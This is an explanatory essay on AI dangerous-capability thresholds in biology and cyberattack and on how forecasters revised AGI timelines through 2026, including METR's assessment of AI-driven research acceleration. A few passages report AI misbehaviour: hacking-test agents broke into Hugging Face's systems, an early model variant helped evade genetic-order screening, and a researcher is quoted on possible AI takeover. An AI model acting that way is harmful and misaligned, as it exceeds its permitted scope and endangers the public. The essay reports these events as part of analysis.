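The uncertainty is now about the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. If Anthropic follows the pattern of 2025, it may one day apply stronger safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the higher threshold, so a forecaster should expect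 that decision before there is proof of a crossing.

OpenAI's tests put its models further from the equivalent level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for signs of Critical biological capability, three of them new. In all four, the model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional mark on every test. On one, it scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, against a mark of 0.60. At that pace, OpenAI's models would reach the mark in two more generations. On another, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, so there was no upward trend to project forward. OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to set the marks on the new tests, and it expects to change those marks.

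GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, also has a High rating for biology, EconoTimes reported. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes" from earlier models rather than a clear jump in biological capability. SecureBio was more concerned that an early variant, which it tested with the outer layer of safeguards off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of genetic orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that always refused. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

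### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers a virologist's questions well may be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. In an earlier trial, described in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), RAND asked 45 people to plan a biological attack. Groups with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than groups with the internet alone. But the trial used early models and required no laboratory work.

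Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one and working without instruction. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

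Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict these results.

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, though, so the result could also be due to chance.

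The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. They may have been less wrong about the relative benefit of AI. Their medians implied that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is wide because so few people succeeded.

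Hong and colleagues also found signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the work's 22 steps. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often made mistakes on the most technical task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

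*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* assumes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of people who can make a virus. The trial's counts give a 95% interval for AI's effect that runs from a decrease of about ten points to an increase of about seven. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not help that much, at least for novices working alone for eight weeks.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small revision seems reasonable, because the trial covered one route to an outbreak and used models that were already ageing. Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a future trial would change the estimates. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it,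 the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. After the next trial, readers can compare the forecasters' actual revisions with these figures.

The forecasters changed their predictions for the laboratory much more. They now expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, down from the 27% they had recently expected for 2025. The new forecasts are based on four successes, which are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, and they allow for little improvement in the models over five years. Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, so they may have overcorrected here.

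People who study biological risk still disagree about how much test scores reveal about danger. Those who are worried can point out that newer models are better, that determined attackers would have more than eight weeks, and that some would have training. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. Sceptics can reply that o3's impressive score in April 2025 did not lead to laboratory success that summer, so a higher score need not either. A new trial with current models would help to settle this. Until then, forecasters should revise their estimates of the danger much less than their estimates of the next score.

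### Cyberattack

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that any new model might reach its High level for cyberattack. The warning gave no date or probability, but it was soon borne out. OpenAI dates its first High model to February 2026, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the first general-purpose model with the corresponding safeguards in March. Because OpenAI both made the forecast and judged the outcome, this is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast from an outsider would have been.

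In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic has no formal threshold for cyberattack, but it still gave the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. A forecast of when Anthropic would declare a cyber threshold would therefore have missed one of the year's most important events. Mythos 5 later scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 in tests such as writing attack programs, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. A forecaster who had assumed in April that every new model would bring a similar leap would have overestimated Mythos 5.

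OpenAI took almost seven months to go from its first High model to its first at the Critical level.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out its lower biological threshold for Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High for cyberattack for the first time |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for cyberattack for Astra |
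| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI judges that Astra is Critical for cyberattack |

OpenAI based its 7 August announcement on tests from the previous few days and a conclusion it had reached the night before. Although it was building Astra, the company had been unsure what the model could do. It took 25 more days to replace "cannot rule out" with a definite judgement, and much of what changed in that time was its knowledge of the model. An outsider's estimate of the probability that Critical capability existed should have risen sharply on both dates.

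Test scores alone would not have justified the second announcement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In trials led by experts, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

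This evidence is much closer to the threshold than anything available for biology. A company can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, which is almost the same as the dangerous act. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so researchers rely on written questions and harmless substitutes. In a 2026 accident outside the laboratory, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards.

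How much damage attackers will do with such models is still uncertain. Defenders can use them to find and repair the same flaws, and companies restrict who can use the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's public model Fable 5 is the same underlying system as Mythos 5, but when its safeguards detect a request related to hacking, they pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. A forecast of when AI will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks is therefore a poor guide to when criminals will be able to use it for such attacks.

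## How forecasters revised their timelines from 2025 to autumn 2026

Most of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts had not answered its 2022 survey, so the thirteen-year shift between the two does not show that any individual researcher changed their mind. Following the same people over time is a better way to learn whether one revision predicts the next. Several forecasters have published enough dates to allow this, and most of them moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

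### The AI Futures Project in 2025

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have left the fullest record of their revisions. Their AGI dates now refer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The table shows Lifland's median dates and his reasons for changing them.

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Main reasons | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 (from 2035) | Early versions of the group's model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI did well on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering | Model and evidence |
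| April 2025 | 2031 | Two finished versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder" | Model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down | Correction and evidence |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model | Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons | Evidence and remeasurement |

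Most of the four-year delay between April and November 2025 came from better modelling rather than from news about AI. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin explains one fault in the group's first model. It left out the fact that further improvements become harder to find as AI improves, so a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Including this moved the dates one to two years later.

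Lifland had not fully trusted the first model. Its two versions gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he published a forecast of 2030 because, he said, the model might contain mistakes or leave out something important. He added a year to get his date for AGI. The corrections in July suggest that he was right to be cautious.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later throughout 2025, from 2027 in January to 2028 in February, the end of 2029 in August, and December 2030 by the following January. The passage of time explains little of this, because even if he had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving during 2025, a year without it would have moved his median by only a few months. His main reason for the February change was an argument by Lifland and a colleague about how far AI systems would still be from full automation after mastering the benchmarks. In November he said events were running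 somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

Some of the revision that newspapers reported never happened. When the scenario was published, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers compared the year in the scenario's title with the later medians, and wrote as if the group had been confident of 2027 and then backed down. A forecaster who thinks the event could be very late often has a median later than her most likely year, so comparing her old most likely year with her new median makes her seem to have revised her forecast when she may not have.

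### The reversal in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which opens, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By then the group had replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, so its coding forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. The medians below are all for the Automated Coder.

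| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New time horizons, faster assumed growth and, for Kokotajlo, a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new methods and a clearer condition |

The group gave four main reasons in April. It had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Partly because of these changes, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Finally, Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

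These four reasons overlap as evidence. The first three all rest on METR's measurements, and METR's change of tasks had shortened the estimated doubling time even for models it had already tested. The fourth is a judgement about a model whose results were already part of the second. It may still be a good judgement, since someone who uses a model for real work learns things that a benchmark doesn't measure.

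*We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026), a critique named after the software that programmers use to record every change to their code, attributes about half of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift to the lower requirement. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A time horizon of three years is three times as long as one of one year, so the lower requirement saves

log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings,

which is about six months at his new doubling time or nine months at his old one. The essay complains that the only public explanation for so large a change was that a model was impressive. It also notes that the requirement had been six months in the original *AI 2027* forecast before the group raised it to three years. A reader who saw only the medians could not have told how much of the shift came from measurements and how much from this one number.

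The group also mentioned that some researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some did expect it must be slight evidence that one will. This follows from conservation of expected evidence. But the group already knew these opinions in January, so the only new information in April was that the researchers had not changed their minds.

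In August the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Its preferred new method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift is u, the method assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median estimates: an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The wait is then

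5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to May 2028. The group's full model gives an earlier date because it lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more coding tasks. A second new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company.

Kokotajlo got almost the same date from the two new methods as from the old one, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had each used one method independently, because he chose the uncertain numbers for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing these numbers, but conceded that it might have unconsciously favored its existing views.

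The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group's earlier documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for such delays, though some of its members had been assuming the opposite. A change like this can move a forecast even if the forecaster has learned nothing new. Suppose she gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030 if nobody intervenes, and a 20% chance that governments will delay it beyond then. Her forecast is 0.8 × 60% = 48%. If she starts to publish the 60% figure instead, her published forecast rises by 12 points.

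The medians moved by about half a year between April and August, which is little compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070. Their next revision, in November, was much larger.

### Whether one revision predicted the next

The table compares two rules for predicting each of Lifland's AGI dates. The first assumes that he repeats his last revision, and the second assumes that he keeps his previous date. In December 2024 he had just moved his date from 2035 to 2032, so the first rule gives 2029 as his next date and the second gives 2032.

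| Date of forecast | If he repeated his last revision | If he did not move | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2029 | 2032 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2033 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | 2037 | 2035 | Mid-2033 |
| Average error | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | |

Someone who extrapolated from earlier revisions would have got the direction right in two of four cases, with a larger average error than someone who expected no change. Extrapolation would have done worse on Kokotajlo's forecasts. In the twelve months to January 2026, his forecast moved about three and a half years later. Another year like that would have moved it to 2034, but in April he brought it back to about mid-2029.

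Lifland's longer record gives more support to the idea that forecasters revise too slowly, but the evidence is weak at best. His forecast was 2060 in 2021, and he moved it to 2050 the next year, when AI's scores on MATH and MMLU showed that he had badly underestimated progress. He then moved it earlier four more times before first moving it later. He made eight revisions from 2021 to April 2026, and five of the last seven went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction had been a coin toss, there would have been a 23% chance of at least five repeats.

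The reversals make it hard to say how Lifland or Kokotajlo could have revised "all the way" in 2025 by looking at their own past revisions. Their forecasts had been moving later, and extrapolating that trend would have taken them further from the forecasts they held a few months afterwards. They could only have done better by finding the model's faults sooner, or by giving more weight to the possibility that time horizons would keep growing quickly.

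The reversals do not prove that the 2025 revisions were mistakes, since a forecaster may return to an old date with much better reasons than she had the first time. The group's correction for improvements becoming harder to find was still right in April 2026, even though faster growth then moved its dates in the opposite direction.

### Greenblatt's round trip

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts are easier to compare over time because he has given probabilities for one fixed claim, that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, put the probability at about 25% at the beginning of 2025. Redwood Research reported that in August 2025 he lowered it to about 15%, and lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. In April 2026 he raised the 2029 figure back to roughly 26%.

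He lowered it in 2025 because he had thought very fast progress was plausible that year, and it didn't happen. Full automation by 2029 probably required AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. To reach that level, time horizons would have had to double every 96 days, and he expected them to double about every 170 days. A reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

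Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering) explains why Greenblatt changed his forecast back. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were clearly better than he had expected. This alone gave him little reason to revise, since some models will always beat the trend, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again. In his own trials, AI agents also did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects after he had spent an hour or two writing guidance.

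The projects were unusual because the agents could easily check their own work and keep correcting their mistakes. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about twenty times as long. He still found that AI systems had poor judgement about what was worth doing, and that their judgement was improving more slowly than their other abilities. This is a reason to move to 26% but not much further, because most AI research is harder to check.

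The limits on large revisions show how surprising his round trip should have been. Someone at 25% has at most a 75/85 chance of ever falling to 15%, and someone at 15% has at most a 15/26 chance of ever rising to 26%. The chance of both is at most

75/85 × 15/26 ≈ 51%.

His two revisions could easily have come from a forecaster who reasoned perfectly. The movement test also cannot settle whether he revises too much, because the two revisions add up to only about 0.02.

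Greenblatt called his guesses unstable. In the week before he published the April figures, he had moved somewhat towards later dates just by thinking more, so a few points of any of his revisions may be noise. The definition of the milestone also matters. He gave 30% for a weaker milestone, at which a company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. Anyone who compared that 30% with his earlier 25% would have overstated the rise.

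### Wiblin and Christiano

Wiblin reviewed the evidence twice, in January and July 2026. In January he explained why people in the AI industry had grown less excited during 2025. They had hoped that training models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, would also make them good at messier work such as organising an event, but it mostly had not. He also thought that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from running them for longer on each question. Companies could not repeat that increase soon because they didn't have enough chips. Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

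He said he was not very confident in this explanation. Each time one way of improving models had reached diminishing returns, companies had found another. By July he thought his January review might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Opus 4.5 had come out two months before he recorded it, and programmers had already begun saying AI agents could handle substantial projects alone.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he moved his own timeline about a year earlier. His list of reasons is a good example of how to revise:

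| Evidence from 2026 | Effect on his timeline |
|---|---|
| Useful AI agents arrived about a year sooner than he expected | Earlier |
| AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected | Earlier |
| Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research | Earlier |
| Claude Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend | Earlier |
| Longer thinking turned out to be less expensive than he had believed | Earlier |
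| AI disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Unclear |
| Time horizons doubled every four months | None, because he had expected it |
| AI was still bad at messy work such as running a café | Later |

The growth in time horizons was the most discussed evidence of the year, but it gave Wiblin no reason to revise his forecast because it matched what he had expected. Someone who had expected time horizons to double every seven months should have revised theirs. In his point about the cost of thinking, Wiblin partly retracted a claim from January. Redwood Research had since found that AI systems cost about 3% as much as people on METR's tasks, and that this percentage had not risen as the tasks got longer, so one reason for the pessimism of 2025 was at least partly wrong.

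Wiblin also quotes a March statement by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government but was writing in a personal capacity. Christiano said the world was at around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021, presumably meaning that AI had progressed faster than in nine out of ten of the futures he had considered. He thought that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive in one to four years without any break in existing trends.

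A well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes at or beyond her 90th percentile one time in ten, so this was a moderate surprise. Part of Christiano's reason was that he no longer saw strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon. Losing a reason for doubt should make a forecaster more worried, but only as worried as she would have been without it. By November he had gone further and thought a takeover by AI systems was possible within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

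### Many forecasters and one panel

One forecaster charted the AGI dates of people who had published at least two forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, nearly everyone who revised their date moved it later, including Dario Amodei, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the chart who revised their date moved it earlier.

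The chart is approximate. People meant different things by AGI, and some changed their own definitions between forecasts. Its maker grouped the forecasts under four dates and had to guess some of the 80% intervals. The chart also leaves out anyone who published only once, and people who have changed their minds are probably more likely to publish again. The agreement in early 2026 is therefore partly due to who appears on the chart.

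The forecaster took the pattern as a reason to revise immediately, because he thought he would probably follow the others soon. That is reasonable if he trusts their evidence and expects to agree with it once he has studied it, but it would be a mistake if he were only extrapolating from earlier revisions. Extrapolation would have misled him at the start of 2025, after two years of movement towards earlier dates, and again at the end of that year.

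LEAP's panellists answer whether or not they have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them between June and August 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 9 is a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture).

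| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more than that. The panel moved in both directions, unlike the people on the chart. One point is a lot on this scale, though, so the 74% could include people who moved most of the way from electricity to agriculture.

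LEAP's apparent steadiness also depends on when the institute asked. Its two surveys came before and after the pessimism of late 2025, so they would have missed anyone who became doubtful in the autumn and returned to their earlier view by spring. Lifland's median for AGI was 2033 in July 2025 and about mid-2033 in April 2026. If he had published only those two forecasts, he would seem to have barely changed his mind. The institute would need to repeat the question several more times to learn whether one revision predicts the next.

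LEAP's dates for AGI are much later than those of the forecasters above. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

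These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. If the experts' medians are treated as one person's forecast, the overall chance is 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. The panellists would also have to notice and agree that AGI had arrived, which could take years. Even so, differences in definition cannot explain most of the gap of over twenty years between the panellists and Lifland.

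### How far forecasters copied one another

The people who revised in public know one another and read one another's work. In 2024, Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Three years earlier, he had discounted such views because he thought people drawn to AI safety were unusually likely to hold them. In August 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. When Cotra returned to the subject in November 2026 with *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments.

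In one case it is possible to estimate the effect. Kokotajlo thought the evidence from Anthropic's staff implied that coding uplift minus one was doubling every 3.5 months. He used five months in August partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. In his simple model this adds

4.25 × (5 − 3.5) ≈ 6 months

to the date of the Automated Coder. Here copying made him more cautious, and it may well have made his forecast better, since three people's judgement of an uncertain number is usually more reliable than one's.

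Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder moved together but did not converge. They were a little over two years apart in January 2026, two years apart in April and a little over two years apart in August. If the forecasters had mainly copied one another's conclusions, the gap should have narrowed. The pattern is what we would expect from two people who shared a model and reacted to the same new data. Greenblatt and Wiblin also cited METR's time horizons and the success of Claude Opus 4.5, so shared evidence can explain much of the common movement.

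Shared evidence reduces what an outsider can learn from several forecasts about as much as copying does. If the errors of five such forecasters had a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, their forecasts would together be only as informative as those of about 1.3 independent forecasters, by the formula for correlated errors. On that assumption, the series of revisions in spring 2026 provided little more evidence than one careful revision would have.

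## How far one report should move a forecast: the METR assessment of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 and named the assessment as its biggest reason. Other forecasters read the assessment and changed their forecasts much less, either because they doubted it or because they had already expected something like it.

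### What METR found

METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on eleven weeks of unusually close access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train the models), staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

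METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this index, and since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. METR estimates the ratio of these rates at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

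Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

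Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to decide whether to trust the 80% as an expert opinion. One reason to trust it is that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). That makes the team less likely to have read acceleration into the data.

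### How the AI Futures Project revised

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. A simple calculation gives the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speedup from AI is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

Both inputs are uncertain, so the speedup could be much smaller or larger.

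| Overall rate compared with before | Speedup if AI causes 80% of the increase | Speedup if AI causes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. Each run of the model starts with different plausible values for uncertain quantities, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and produces a different history of AI progress. The group responded to METR's estimate by keeping only the runs in which the speedup in November 2026 matched it. The model's probability that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by a certain date, given the speedup, is the share of the remaining runs in which one arrives by then.

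The filtered model's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. The group then also required runs to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, which gave later dates. In most runs that matched only the November figure, the speedup had been growing faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler forecasts.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
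|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about which research to do keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates | The speedup that researchers report from AI keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation as they have recently | Late 2027 |
| Speedup per ECI point | Each further point on the index adds more speedup than the last | July or December 2027 |
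| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |

The speedup-per-point method gives December if the staff estimates are accurate. It gives July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because the whole speedup would then have happened in the past year. The first three methods leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more research, which could make their dates too late. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the dates that depend on their estimates too early.

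These methods agree fairly well, but they provide much less evidence than five independent studies would, because they depend heavily on what METR and Anthropic reported about one company over about a year. If Anthropic's recent progress turned out to have another cause, several of the dates would become later at the same time.

All the contributors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and he was the member who expected it soonest.

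### Whether to doubt the model or the measurement

The filtered model is an example of conditionalization. The group kept the model's existing assumptions, so its August model already implied roughly what a speedup of 1.7 in November would mean, and anyone could have filtered it then. But a forecaster who adopts the filtered result unchanged assumes that the measurement is right and the model is sound. When something happens that was very unlikely under the model, she has reason to question both.

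Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 4% chance that the speedup is at least 1.7. She thinks that if it is, METR had an 80% chance of reporting roughly what it did. If the speedup is smaller, METR had a chance m of reporting the same thing, because of noise, a wrong guess about AI's share, or something in the hidden evidence. After reading the assessment, her credence in the large speedup should be

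(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × m).

Suppose also that she gives an 80% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if the speedup is at least 1.7, and a 15% chance if it is smaller. Her forecast before the assessment was 0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 15% ≈ 18%. These figures are invented except for the 4%, which is the upper limit from Kokotajlo's model.

| Chance of such a report if the speedup is smaller (m) | Credence in a speedup of 1.7 or more | Forecast for the end of 2027 |
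|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 1% | 77% | 65% |
| 5% | 40% | 41% |
| 10% | 25% | 31% |
| 20% | 14% | 24% |

The first row shows the result of filtering, which treats the measurement as certain. A 5% chance of a misleading report is enough to halve her forecast, because she initially thought the large speedup so unlikely. A value of m below 5% is hard to justify, since a true speedup of 1.5 could easily have led METR to write much the same report. A forecaster who trusted the 4% completely should therefore have revised only part of the way.

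But she probably should not have trusted it completely. Suppose she had put only 70% on her model and 30% on rival views that gave the large speedup a 30% chance. Her starting credence would have been

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 30% ≈ 12%.

With m at 5%, the assessment then raises it to 68%, and her forecast for the end of 2027 goes from 23% to 59%. Her confidence in her own model falls from 70% to 40%, because the rival views better predicted what METR found. She revises her forecast less if she doubts the measurement and more if she doubts her model.

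Doubt about the model should also affect her predictions. The 80% came from a model in which a large speedup leads quickly to full automation. If the rival views give only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 even with the speedup, her forecast rises to 44% instead of 59%. She can be fairly sure that her old model underestimated progress so far and still be unsure about the date it now gives.

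Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Their published forecast of some time in 2027 draws on the slower methods as well as the filtered median of February. This is sensible, since a new forecast should not rely solely on a model that has just failed badly.

### Reasons to move further

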